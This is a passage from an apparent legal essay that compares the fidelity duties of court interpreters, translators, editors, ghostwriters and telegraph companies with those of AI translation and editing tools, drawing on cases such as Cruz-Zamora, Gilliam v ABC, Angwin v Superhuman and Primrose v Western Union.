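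The appeals courts remain divided. In *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023), the District Court of the Virgin Islands noted the split and found no ruling from its own appeals court to follow. Even within the Ninth Circuit, Judge Berzon questioned whether *Nazemian* had survived *Crawford*, in *United States v. Claudio Romo-Chavez* (2012). The Eleventh Circuit has since shown that *Charles* has limits by allowing translated transcripts of recorded calls without the original translator, because the defence could cross-examine an agent who had checked the transcripts and a man who had taken part in the calls.

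*Charles* gives the more accurate account of what interpreters do, and some interpreters agree with it. *Requiring the Police Interpreter's In-Court Testimony*, Tamura's study of about 300 US cases, describes a brief in which the Massachusetts Association of Court Interpreters attacked the conduit theory for presuming that interpreting is "an objective and precise process". The association wanted interpreters to testify. But police forces use telephone interpreters constantly, and bringing each one to court would be slow and expensive. A recording reduces that difficulty, because another qualified person can check the translation and answer questions about it.

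In *Lucas-Hernandez*, the court applied the *Nazemian* factors to a border patrol agent who did his own translating. The agent had taken a two-month Spanish course and admitted he was not fluent enough to hold a conversation. The prosecution argued that the factors were irrelevant because there had been no interpreter. The court replied that it was "even more critical" to assess someone whose language skills nobody had tested, although it upheld the conviction on other evidence.

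The conduit theory determines who bears the risk of an unproven mistake, but it does not itself impose a duty on anyone. The same question of risk arose when telegraph companies garbled business offers. The theory is easier to defend when the interpreter has sworn to add nothing and has the skill to keep that promise. A writing tool that routinely changes tone and emphasis is much harder to call a conduit, even if its vendor describes it as neutral.

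### Machine translation at the roadside

US courts have mostly dealt with machine translation in disputes over police searches. Officers generally need a warrant or some other legal ground to search a car, but a driver can consent. The prosecution then has to prove that the consent was voluntary, which requires that the driver understood the question.

*United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a 2018 case in the federal district court in Kansas, began when a state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and typed questions to him into Google Translate. The trooper recalled typing "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?", and Cruz-Zamora answered with something like "yeah, yeah, go". The search turned up about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

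Google Translate rendered the first of those questions as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". *Buscar* means to look for something, and when an interpreter put the Spanish back into the program, it returned "Can I find the car?". Two professional interpreters testified that the Spanish was a literal translation but not how a Spanish speaker would ask to search a vehicle. One counted nine times during the stop when the driver indicated that he did not understand.

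The judge excluded the drugs from evidence. The police camera had recorded the driver's answers but not the questions on the screen, so nobody could establish what he had agreed to. The judge also rejected the prosecution's argument that the trooper had relied on Google in good faith, because the trooper had chosen the tool himself and had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable.

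Other courts have been more lenient about the same word. In *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), a Texas court accepted an officer's reliance on "Puedo buscar". The officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the car, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. The judge in *Cruz-Zamora* distinguished the case on those facts.

In a later case, *Ramirez-Mendoza*, Google Translate used a different verb, *registrar*. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* recounts that the court was not persuaded the program had translated the request correctly, partly because the prosecution offered no evidence that the verb meant "to search". *Registrar* is a normal Spanish verb for a police search, so the prosecution may have lost on that point despite a correct translation, simply because it had not called anyone to confirm it.

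These rulings depend on the facts, and the technology has changed since 2018. The interpreters in *Cruz-Zamora* testified that Google Translate could not take context into account, but translation tools built on large language models can. The judge's other reasons still apply to a better tool. An officer should keep a record of what the tool displayed and use a more reliable method when one is available and the person's rights depend on the answer.

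None of these decisions made Google liable. In effect, they counted a doubtful translation against the prosecution, because the officer had chosen the tool and the prosecution had to prove consent. For the purposes of a fidelity duty, the trooper was the user and his question was the source text. A faithful translation would also have protected the driver, because he would have known what he was being asked.

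If software translated a confession, there would be no interpreter to cross-examine. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that a map marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay, because a program is not a person making a statement. If courts extend that reasoning to translation, the right that Charles won would be of little use to a defendant whose words were machine-translated. The defence would have to challenge the program's reliability instead, ideally with the original recording and an expert.

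### Translators outside court

Most translators swear no oath, so their duty comes mainly from their contracts, and what those require varies by country. In England, a translator who makes no stronger promise owes the client reasonable care and skill, a standard that a competent professional can meet and still make a mistake. German courts generally treat a translation job as a contract for work, a *Werkvertrag*, under which the translator owes a correct result. If a translation says "now" where it should say "not", a German client can demand a correction without proving carelessness, though damages usually still depend on fault.

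Readers who rely on a translation usually have no contract with the translator, but in the United States they may be able to sue for negligent misrepresentation. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts limits such claims for financial loss to the person or limited group for whom the supplier intended the information, or to whom the supplier knew the client would pass it. A translator who translates accounts for a named bank could owe that bank a duty, while someone who reads one translated review among thousands would have a much weaker claim.

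Translators can also vouch for their work in writing. US immigration rules require foreign-language documents to be filed with a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent in the language. Germany authorises sworn translators, and its civil courts presume that a translation they certify is correct and complete, although the other side can still prove a mistake. Software cannot make either declaration. A competent person could check a machine's draft and certify it, and would then answer for its errors.

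The international texts use stronger language but have less legal force. The Translator's Charter, which the International Federation of Translators adopted in 1963 and revised in 1994, requires a translation to render exactly the idea and form of the original, and calls this fidelity "both a moral and legal obligation". It distinguishes a faithful translation from a literal one, and allows translators to adapt a work so that readers in another language can feel its atmosphere and deeper meaning. Although the charter is not law, a court could treat it as evidence of what competent translators do.

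UNESCO's non-binding 1976 recommendation on translators is mostly about their rights, including copyright, pay and credit. In it, UNESCO also asks professional organisations to define translators' duties, among them a guarantee that the translation will be faithful to the original.

Both texts treat the translator as a kind of author, which a court interpreter is not. Under the UNESCO recommendation, publishers should not change a translation without the translator's agreement. Readers may prefer one translator's version of a novel to another's. A literary translator is supposed to be faithful to the novel and to write well in the new language, which would be impossible under a strict duty to add nothing.

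### Human review in health care

US health regulators have dealt with machine translation more directly. A regulation of 2024, 45 CFR 92.201, implements the ban on discrimination in the Affordable Care Act. It applies to hospitals, insurers and other health programmes that receive federal money. They may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

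- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Dosage instructions and surgical consent forms plainly require review. A notice about parking probably does not.

*Language, Culture, And Medical Tragedy* (Price-Wise, 2008) describes a 1980 Florida case in which a mistranslation led to the wrong treatment. The family of 18-year-old Willie Ramirez told hospital staff that he was *intoxicado*, meaning that something he ate or drank had made him ill. Nobody called a professional interpreter, and the staff took the word to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose. He actually had bleeding in the brain, and he was left quadriplegic. The malpractice settlement was worth a reported $71 million over his lifetime.

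The regulation places the duty on the hospital, not the company that supplies the translation software. This makes sense because the hospital knows whether a text is a consent form or a parking notice, and can pay for a reviewer. But the company may know far more about how often its tool makes mistakes.

The review requirement took effect in July 2024. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation concerning gender identity, but the ruling did not affect the translation clause. Political support for the clause has weakened. In March 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had guided federal language-access policy since 2000. The revocation did not repeal the health regulation, which rests on a statute, but the health department could withdraw the review requirement through a new rulemaking.

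### Do the same reasons apply to AI tools?

The strictest of these duties arise where the speaker cannot check the result. A deaf caller cannot hear the operator, and Charles could not judge the interpreter's English. In these settings, a mistake can also do serious harm, such as a wrongful conviction or the wrong treatment. Finally, relay operators and court interpreters should not add their own opinions or style, because they are not employed for either.

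Users usually can't check an AI translator's output either. Suppose the roofer's customer writes in Spanish that the leak is not fully fixed, and the tool posts version B in English. A customer who reads no English cannot see the mistake. Translating the output back into Spanish would probably reveal it, as it revealed the trouble with *buscar*, but few people will do that for a review. Users whose posts X translates automatically are worse off, because they may never see the translation.

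The stakes are more varied because the same program can translate a menu, a review and a consent form, and the vendor may not know which it is handling. This favours the health regulation's approach, which adds a safeguard where the text is important, over a courtroom standard for every use. The idea that a translator has no separate voice suits reviews, messages and official documents, where the user wants to say the same thing in another language, but it suits literary translation badly, whether a person or a program does the work.

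The main difference with an AI editor is that the user can check its output. The customer who typed the English source text can read version B and see the word "now". Experiments by Röttger and colleagues suggest that many users would miss it, but a court is likely to give some weight to the fact that they could have checked. The difference is smaller for someone writing in a second language, who may be unable to tell whether a polished sentence still means what they intended.

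A bad edit usually has minor consequences, but the vendor can foresee exceptions. People use the same tools for asylum statements, complaints to the police and letters to their doctors, where a bad edit could do as much damage as poor interpreting.

Whether an editor should change the user's tone depends on what the user asked for. Someone who tells a tool to make a complaint more professional wants it softened, which a court interpreter must never do. The relay rule allows for such requests, because the operator repeats everything unless the user specifically asks for a summary. Under the same approach, a tool told to proofread the roofer review would stay close to version A, while one told to rewrite it could change the tone. Neither command would authorise version C's accusation of taking the money.

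The ban on "intentionally altering" a conversation would be a poor model for either kind of tool. It works for human operators because they may be tempted to soften an insult or shorten a tedious call. Software that replaces "not" with "now" has no such motive, so a duty modelled on the ban would almost never apply to it. The verbatim rule and the German contract for work avoid this problem because they depend on the result, and negligence avoids it because it depends on how carefully the vendor built and tested the tool.

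## How far may an editor or ghostwriter change someone's words?

An editor or ghostwriter may make almost any change the named author agrees to, either in a contract or by approving the finished text. Neither promises to reproduce the author's words, because both are hired to change them. A publisher may hire an editor to cut a slow chapter, and a politician may hire a ghostwriter to write sentences the politician would not have written. Neither could do this work under a court interpreter's duty to add and omit nothing.

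Unlike a deaf caller or a foreign defendant, an author can also normally read the edited text and correct it before publication. Courts therefore look mainly at whether the author agreed to a change, and less at how faithful it was.

This protection is weaker where the editor works for the publisher. Newspapers commonly say they may edit readers' letters for length and clarity, and people who write in on those terms rarely see a proof. A damaging edit may still be defamatory, as an altered quotation can be.

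Contracts can set different rules for different kinds of changes. The BBC's 1970s agreement with the comedy group Monty Python, reproduced in a footnote in *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), let the BBC make minor alterations to a script on its own. It could make larger ones to avoid a lawsuit or disrepute, but only if a senior manager decided to, normally after asking the writer. Structural alterations generally needed the writer's consent, which the writer could not unreasonably withhold.

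A structural change can be short. Open Rights Group's *Moral rights* mentions an earlier case, *Frisby v BBC*, in which a playwright relied on a similar clause to block changes to his script in a dispute over a single line.

### Monty Python against ABC

Monty Python's agreement with the BBC gave nobody the right to alter a programme after recording, and the group kept every right it had not granted. The BBC still sold American distribution rights to Time-Life Films under a contract that allowed cuts to fit commercials, censorship rules and time slots. The US network ABC asked the group for permission to broadcast excerpts, and the group refused. ABC then arranged with Time-Life to show two 90-minute specials, each combining three half-hour episodes. The BBC assured the group's representative that ABC had firmly promised not to "segment" the episodes.

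When ABC broadcast the first special in October 1975, 24 of the 90 minutes were missing. Some were cut to make room for commercials, and ABC said the rest was offensive or obscene. The cuts included the words "hell" and "damn", although ABC had scheduled the specials for 11:30 at night. In one sketch, a father sorts words into "woody" and "tinny" ones until his choices become sexual, and his wife pours a bucket of water over him. ABC's version left out the middle of the scene, so he went abruptly from dry to soaked.

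The group sued in December, 11 days before the second special. The trial judge agreed that the cuts had damaged the work but refused to stop a broadcast so close to its date. In 1976 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ordered a preliminary injunction against further broadcasts. At that stage the court had to decide only whether the group was likely to win at trial.

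Judge Lumbard gave two grounds. The first combined contract with copyright. Monty Python owned the copyright in the scripts and had licensed the BBC to use them on limited terms. The BBC had given Time-Life permission to edit, but it had no such right to give, so ABC's broadcast probably infringed the group's copyright. The group could therefore enforce the limits of its contract against ABC, which had never signed it. Lumbard still left licensees a little latitude to fit a work to their own style or standards.

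The second ground was misrepresentation. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibited false descriptions of goods and services and false claims about their origin. ABC had correctly credited Monty Python as the writers and performers, but Lumbard reasoned that a true credit on a badly distorted programme can still mislead. Viewers had received a "mere caricature" of the group's talents and would blame the group for it.

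Judge Gurfein agreed with the result but doubted the second ground. He wrote that the Lanham Act dealt with false labels, so ABC could fix the problem by announcing that the group had not approved the cuts. The majority replied that viewers who tuned in late would miss the announcement, and that no viewer could compare the broadcast with the original.

That exchange helps in judging the labels platforms now put on machine-made text. When X translates a post, readers can switch back to the original, so the label does more than ABC's could have done. A reader of version B of the roofer review has no original to compare it with, and probably no label either.

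### The moral right of integrity

Lumbard traced the misrepresentation claim to moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to a work rather than the income from it. The main international rule is Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the principal copyright treaty. It gives authors the right to claim authorship and the right of integrity, which lets them object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification that would harm their honour or reputation. Authors keep the right of integrity even after selling the copyright.

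France gives authors more than the treaty requires. Their moral rights last forever, they cannot sign them away in advance, and they need not prove damage to their reputation. In 1991 France's highest civil court sided with the heirs of the American director John Huston when they objected to a colourised version of his film *The Asphalt Jungle*, although the US studio owned the copyright.

German copyright law also forbids a licensee to alter a work without agreement, except for changes that the author could not refuse in good faith. This exception resembles the small latitude allowed in *Gilliam*, and would cover version A's punctuation changes if the roofer review qualified as a work. The review probably doesn't qualify, because copyright requires some creativity and a plain sentence about a leak has very little.

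In Germany, the general right of personality can protect a person's words even when copyright does not. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice considered a lawyer's letter demanding that a newspaper correct an article about his client. The newspaper cut the letter and printed it among its readers' letters, so it looked like the lawyer's own opinion. The court held that publishing a person's words in altered form without their consent can violate this right. Of the rules about editing, this is the closest to a fidelity duty, because it protects ordinary people and ordinary text. However, it applies to someone who publishes the altered words, and a vendor that only returns a draft to its user is in a different position.

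UK law is weaker. CopyrightUser's *The Mutilated Work* explains that authors can waive the right of integrity and that it expires with the copyright. It also doesn't cover translations of written works, or articles written for newspapers and magazines. The British Copyright Council summarises the right as protection against changes that could harm the author's reputation, which a change of meaning may not do. Version B is false but hardly dishonours the customer. Version C invents an accusation, so it comes closer to the harm the right covers.

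Writers in the United States have almost no moral rights. When the country joined the Berne Convention in 1989, Congress decided that existing law, including the Lanham Act, already gave enough protection. A 1990 statute created a right of integrity for paintings, sculptures and a few other kinds of visual art, but not for text. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court weakened the Lanham Act's protection for writers by holding that the "origin" of goods means whoever made the physical product, not whoever wrote the words inside it. That ruling cast doubt on *Gilliam*'s second ground.

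The copyright ground is still valid, but it would rarely help the user of a writing tool. Platforms' terms usually include a licence to modify what users post. An American author also has to register a work before suing over it, and people rarely register reviews. Contract law may help a little more. Gurfein cited *Granz v. Harris* (1952) for the rule that a promise to credit an author implies a promise not to change the work so much that the credit becomes false.

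### What a ghostwriter's client approves

A ghostwriting contract usually gives the client the copyright and final approval of the text. The ghostwriter delivers an outline, then sample chapters, then full drafts, and the client can demand changes at each stage. Part of the fee often depends on the client's acceptance.

The contract also divides the risk of error. Ghostwriters typically warrant, or formally promise, that what they add is original and does not defame anyone. Clients give a similar warranty for the facts they supply. Each side indemnifies the other, agreeing to cover the cost if its own promise proves false. If a ghostwriter had expanded the customer's line into version C, the ghostwriter would have added the accusation about the money. Under a typical contract, the ghostwriter would then pay if the roofer sued, unless the customer had knowingly taken responsibility for the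 accusation. Vendors of writing tools usually make the user responsible for the output instead, through their standard terms.

Once clients approve a draft, its words count as their own, even if they read it carelessly. In 1991 the basketball player Charles Barkley complained that his autobiography misquoted him, and admitted that he should have read it first.

Publishing someone's words without their approval can violate their rights. The former German chancellor Helmut Kohl recorded hundreds of hours of interviews for his memoirs with a ghostwriter, Heribert Schwan. After they fell out, Schwan published his own book of Kohl's remarks, many of them insulting to other politicians. In 2017 a court in Cologne awarded Kohl €1 million because the book violated his right of personality. Kohl died before the judgment was final, and higher courts ruled that his widow could not inherit the claim,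 though they kept a ban on many of the quotations.

Publishers can reduce the risk by stating that the named author has not approved the text. In 2011 Canongate published a ghostwritten memoir by Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, after he tried to cancel the contract. It titled the book *Julian Assange: The Unauthorised Autobiography*. Assange complained that he had not corrected or checked the draft, but the title made clear that he had not approved it.

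### Putting a name to words the person did not write

English law has a specific remedy when a publisher does not disclose that the person named as author didn't write the work. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives everyone the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Moral rights a non event again*, this was the only moral right in the UK before that act.

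In 1970 the *News of the World* ran a first-person article about the singer Dorothy Squires and her marriage to the actor Roger Moore. Squires had talked to a reporter but had not written the article. She sued under her legal name, and a jury awarded her £100 for the false attribution and far more for libel. The newspaper appealed and lost. The case note *Moore v News of the World* records that the judge had been right to let the jury decide what impression the article gave readers.

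*Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998) concerned parodies of the published diaries of Alan Clark, a Conservative politician. The London *Evening Standard* ran a weekly column headed "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", next to his photograph. In an introduction, the newspaper named the journalist Peter Bradshaw in capitals and said he was imagining what Clark might have written. O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law report*, recounts that Mr Justice Lightman still found that a substantial number of readers would think Clark was the author. He banned the format and ordered an inquiry into damages, but said parodies could continue if the newspaper made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough.

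The newspaper could not defend itself by arguing that readers would have avoided the mistake had they been more "literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent", Lightman said in remarks quoted by The Independent. His view of how people read is more realistic than the one many software disclaimers rely on.

Clark won on two claims with different tests. To prove passing off, which protects a person's commercial reputation, he had to show that one reasonable reading would mislead a substantial number of people. The case note *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd* explains that the court had to settle on a single meaning for false attribution. False attribution suits an ordinary customer better because it does not depend on having a commercial reputation.

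False attribution can also arise when someone alters a real text. It applies to part of a work, and Gowling WLG's *Moral rights in copyright law* gives the example of a quotation with additions. SEQ Legal says it is common online for a site to adapt someone's text, sometimes to attract search traffic, and still name them as the author. Instagram did something close to this when it attached machine-written headlines to users' posts, if readers would think the users wrote them. However, a company that puts the words online, rather than issuing copies, infringes only if it knows or has reason to believe, perhaps from a user's complaint, that the attribution is false.

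If the customer accepts version C and posts it, section 84 is little help, because the customer, not the vendor, has told the public who wrote the review.

### Grammarly's "experts"

A current American lawsuit raises the same issue, but in this case the machine's words appeared under the editor's name instead of the writer's. In *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the investigative journalist Julia Angwin is suing the owner of Grammarly, a writing tool that the company says has 40 million daily users. In August 2025 Grammarly added Expert Review, a feature for customers who paid $12 a month. It offered comments on their drafts in the names of writers and other public figures, including Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Angwin.

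According to Angwin, Grammarly's software displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" to customers and placed short comments under her name beside passages of their text, such as "Lead with personal stake". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, and another click inserted sample wording into the draft. She had not agreed to any of this and learned of it from another journalist's report. She objects partly on grounds of fidelity, saying that Grammarly guessed from her published work what advice she would give and that she might disagree with the result. A student who got a bad grade after following it might blame her.

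Angwin's legal theory relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, so it does not depend on whether the advice was accurate. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that this right covers the use of someone's name, likeness, voice or reputation, whereas copyright law covers the copying of their creative work. Angwin brings two claims under California law and one under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which require written consent before anyone uses a living person's name for advertising or trade. She also claims unjust enrichment in the alternative. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent.

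The word "inspired" may therefore help Grammarly less than a clear label would have helped the *Evening Standard*. Under the New York statute, a company can be liable for using a name without permission even if nobody was deceived. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), a case in the same district, two people alleged that the AI company Lovo had sold unauthorised AI clones of their voices. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) reports that the judge refused to dismiss their claims under sections 50 and 51 of that statute. The ruling did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

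Angwin filed her suit on 11 March 2026. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, had announced that the company would disable Expert Review and "reimagine" it, according to Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists names without consent*. In June, Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), showed the case before Judge John Koeltl, with no ruling listed.

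Even if Angwin wins, the decision may do little for people whose own drafts a tool distorts. She alleges that Grammarly used her name to sell subscriptions, but a vendor whose tool changes a customer's "not" to "now" gains nothing from the customer's name. Platforms that attract visitors by attaching their own text to users' names have more reason to worry, although they will say that users consented in the terms of service.

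### Is clicking "accept" a form of approval?

A vendor can argue that its users approve the output just as a ghostwriter's client does, because the tool shows them the text and they choose to use it. Some users may not read it, but Barkley didn't read his ghostwritten text either, and the law often holds people to documents they sign without reading. On this view, a fidelity duty would make the vendor liable for its users' carelessness.

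The argument is strong for tools that compose. Someone who asks for a full review based on one line knows that most of the words will be new, so they have good reason to read them. Anyone who reads Version C will see the accusation in it. A customer who posts it has approved it much as a ghostwriter's client approves a draft, though perhaps after seconds of review rather than weeks.

The argument that the user could have checked the text is much weaker for tools that correct. A ghostwriter gives the client a new draft to judge, whereas a vendor that offers a proofreading button implies that the tool will preserve the meaning. That gives the customer a reason not to check whether, for example, "the leak is not fixed" has become "the leak is now fixed." The vendor should not be able to rely on a check that its own description of the tool made seem unnecessary.

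*Gilliam* supports this distinction. ABC argued that Monty Python had approved the cuts because the group's representative knew that commercials would fill about 24 minutes of each special. Lumbard answered that knowing how much would have to be cut did not prove that she had ratified the deletions, especially after assurances that ABC would show the programmes in full. Similarly, a user who knows that a tool will change something has not necessarily agreed to a particular change, especially one the vendor promised not to make.

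A stricter duty is therefore justified in at least two situations, where the user is closer to the deaf caller than to the ghostwriter's client. In the first, the user has no chance to approve the change, as with X's automatic translations and Instagram's headlines. In the second, the user clicks "accept" but had no fair chance to notice the change, because the vendor presented it as a mere correction, buried it in a long document, or produced it in a language the user reads poorly.

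Vendors could make approval more meaningful by borrowing from the BBC agreement. A tool could correct commas and spelling at once but ask separately about any change to a claim, a number or a negation. The customer would have to choose between "not" and "now", shown side by side. This might not work for long if the tool asked too often, since people learn to click through such questions. General warnings had no effect in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, although showing someone the exact word at issue is a different kind of prompt. A proofreading tool that can recognise such a change could usually leave the word alone instead.

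## Is the user bound by words that a tool changed?

Someone who sends an offer or signs a court filing is usually held to the words that arrive, even if a tool changed one of them. Contract law allows some exceptions, and courts worked out many of the arguments for them in disputes over garbled telegrams. Lawyers get much less leeway, because by signing a brief they vouch for what is in it.

### One dot in a telegram

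In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, telegraphed his buying agent in Kansas in a private code. The agent had already bought 50,000 pounds of wool and was waiting for orders before buying more. In the code, "bay" stood for "I have bought", so the message meant that Primrose had bought 500,000 pounds. Between two stations in Kansas, "bay" became "buy", because the letters "a" and "u" differed by a single dot in the Morse code of the time. The agent received an instruction to buy 500,000 pounds. He bought about 300,000, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

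Primrose paid $1.15 to send the message at issue in *Primrose v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (1894). The terms on the back of the form limited the company's liability to that sum unless the sender paid half the fee again to have the message "repeated", or telegraphed back to the first office for comparison. Primrose had not asked for this, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him even though he could not remember ever reading the terms.

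The court found the limit reasonable because a sender who wanted more protection could buy it. It also held that, even without the limit, the company would have owed only the fee for a coded message like this one. Damages for breach of contract normally cover only losses that the other side could have foreseen, and a clerk could not have guessed from "bay all kinds quo" that one wrong letter could cause large losses on wool.

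The protection the company offered was more limited than it sounds. Repeating the message would have cost about 58 cents and would probably have caught the mistake. If the error had still gone through, the terms capped the company's liability at fifty times the fee, or less than $100, and excluded errors in coded messages. Full insurance cost 1% or 2% of the agreed risk, depending on the distance, so Primrose would have paid $200 or $400 to cover a $20,000 loss.

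A later federal decision, *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Coggin*, described the *Primrose* rules as settled law in the federal courts. State courts did not have to follow them, and several had already reached the opposite conclusion. In *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1887), Judge Emery held for Maine's highest court that the same printed limit was void. He reasoned that telegraph companies served the public and fully controlled their staff and instruments, so they should not charge extra for a precaution against their own negligence. Courts in Illinois and Wisconsin had also refused to enforce such limits because, in their view, the ordinary fee already paid for careful service.

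Congress brought interstate telegraphs under federal rate regulation in 1910. In *Western Union v. Esteve Brothers* (1921), the Supreme Court sided with the telegraph companies, holding that the liability limits in a company's official rates bound every sender, even those who had not agreed to them.

### Was there a contract at the wrong price?

*Ayer* also dealt with whether the garbled message bound the sender to its recipient, a question *Primrose* did not raise. A lumber dealer in Bangor offered a Philadelphia buyer 800,000 laths at "two ten net cash", meaning $2.10 per thousand. Western Union dropped the word "ten". The buyer accepted at $2.00 and insisted on that price even after letters between them revealed the mistake. The dealer shipped the laths and sued Western Union for the difference.

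Western Union argued that the dealer had never offered to sell at $2.00, so he did not have to ship at that price and had caused his own loss. Emery admitted that the point was "not easy of solution", because both the dealer and the buyer were innocent. He placed the loss on whichever of them had chosen the telegraph, reasoning that the buyer had no say in how the offer reached him and that business would slow down if people could not safely act on telegrams. A recipient with reason to suspect a mistake would still have to ask before acting. Because the altered price bound the dealer, he recovered his $80 loss from the company.

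Other courts held that a garbled message created no contract on the changed terms. In *Henkel v Pape* (1870), an English buyer who had asked about fifty rifles telegraphed an order for three. The clerk sent "the" instead of "three", and the seller shipped fifty. The court held that the buyer had to pay for only three, because he had authorised the clerk to send only the message as written. Mississippi's Supreme Court took a similar view of telegraph companies in *Shingleur v. Western Union* (1895).

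*Henkel* is more faithful to what the sender meant, but *Ayer* is more practical for everyone who has to act on a message without seeing the original. *Ayer* also left the dealer with a remedy against the company that made the mistake, and the rule would be much harder on senders without one.

A recipient could sometimes sue the telegraph company too. In *New York and Washington Printing Telegraph Co. v. Dryburg* (1860), a customer wired a Philadelphia florist for "two hand bouquets". The operator misread "hand" as an unfinished "hundred" and completed it, so the florist received an order for two hundred bouquets and began cutting flowers. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held the company liable to him. It compared telegraph operators to printers, who must follow their copy. This is the telegraph case closest to autocorrect, because the operator changed the message by trying to fix it.

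### An offer of $1,500 becomes $1,050

Suppose a machinery dealer types an email offering a used lathe for $1,500. Autocorrect changes the price to $1,050, and the dealer sends the email without noticing. The buyer suspects nothing, accepts, and spends $60 to hire a van. The dealer discovers the mistake the next morning, before the buyer has collected the lathe. Similar lathes sell for about $1,400.

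| Rule | Does the $1,050 price bind the dealer? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ayer* | Yes | The dealer gives up $350 of market value, unless the vendor has to pay |
| *Henkel v Pape*, if it extends to autocorrect | No | The buyer loses the bargain and the $60 |
| German Civil Code | No, if the dealer cancels promptly | The dealer pays the $60, and the buyer loses the bargain |
| UNIDROIT Principles | Yes, because the buyer has already hired the van | The dealer, $350 |
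| US law of mistake | Probably | The dealer, $350 |

Section 120 of the German Civil Code lets a sender avoid a declaration, which means cancelling it from the start, if the person or facility used to transmit it did so incorrectly. The sender must act without undue delay after discovering the mistake. Under section 122, a sender who avoids the declaration must compensate the other party for losses from relying on it, even if the sender was not careless. Compensation can't exceed what the other party would have gained from the contract. The sender owes nothing to someone who knew about the mistake or should have known.

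Autocorrect changes a message before anyone transmits it, so it is unclear whether section 120 applies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2005. An online shop's employee had entered a price of €2,650 for a laptop, and the software that copied prices to the website changed it to €245. A customer ordered the laptop, and the shop delivered it before noticing the error. The court let the shop cancel the sale and get the laptop back. It saw no reason to treat a change inside the seller's own system differently from a change on the way to the customer.

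A German sender who never read the message may have more difficulty avoiding it. German courts generally don't allow people to avoid a document they signed without any idea of its contents. They do allow it when the signer had a definite but mistaken belief about the contents. Someone who used a proofreading button has such a belief, because they think the text still makes the offer they typed. Someone who asked a tool to write the whole offer and sent it unread may have had no particular belief about the price.

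The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules for international commercial contracts, which businesses can choose and arbitrators sometimes apply. They treat an error in expressing or transmitting a declaration as the sender's own mistake. The sender can cancel the contract only if the mistake was serious and the sender was not grossly negligent. A further condition must also be met, for example that the other party should have noticed the mistake and it was unfair to stay silent, or that the other party has not yet reasonably acted in reliance on the contract. The dealer could therefore have cancelled before the buyer hired the van, but probably not afterwards.

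In the United States, every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Section 10 covers changes and errors in electronic records sent between the parties. The official comments give the example of a buyer's own computer system changing an order for 100 items into one for 1,000. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the section protects a party who followed it when the other party did not and would have caught the mistake by doing so. The dealer and the buyer had no such procedure.

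Section 10 also protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with an automated system that gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. To qualify, they must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from what they received. An online shop can satisfy this rule by showing a confirmation page before the customer pays. The protection would not help the dealer, who was writing to a person.

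Under section 10, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern everything else. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party that made a serious mistake about a basic assumption may be able to cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The mistaken party must not have taken on the risk of the mistake.

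*Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001) may help the lathe dealer. A newspaper made typesetting and proofreading errors and advertised a dealership's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. Nobody at the dealership had checked the advertisement, and a customer tried to buy the car at that price. California's Supreme Court held that there was a contract but let the dealership cancel it, because the price was 32% too low and the failure to proofread was an honest mistake. The lathe's price is 30% too low, but a court might not consider a $450 shortfall between two businesses unconscionable.

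An English court would probably hold the dealer to the lower price, despite *Henkel*. The dealer's own device made the change and the dealer pressed "send", so there is no separate clerk who exceeded his instructions. English law judges an offer mainly by how it would reasonably appear to the recipient. The exception is a recipient who must have realised the price was wrong, as in *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), where a seller quoted a price per pound for hare skins that the trade sold by the piece.

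The rules that depend on the recipient's suspicions work best when the mistake is obvious. A careful shopper might hesitate at a laptop for €245, but a lathe for $1,050 looks like an ordinary bargain. This matters for AI editing because language models tend to produce plausible text even when they change its meaning. The German rule handles plausible mistakes better, since the dealer can cancel even if the buyer had no reason to suspect anything and has already hired the van. It is also fair to the buyer, because it covers the cost of the van. But a seller who regrets a bad bargain might blame the software, so the dealer should have to prove the change, for example with the saved draft.

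A review is different because it is not usually an offer and creates no contract on its own. If the roofer relies on version B in a dispute over the bill, the customer can answer with the source text, photographs of the leak or a plumber's testimony. Version B is evidence against the customer, but a judge may disbelieve it. Defamation law governs whether the customer is liable to the roofer for version C.

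### ChatGPT and the checked brief

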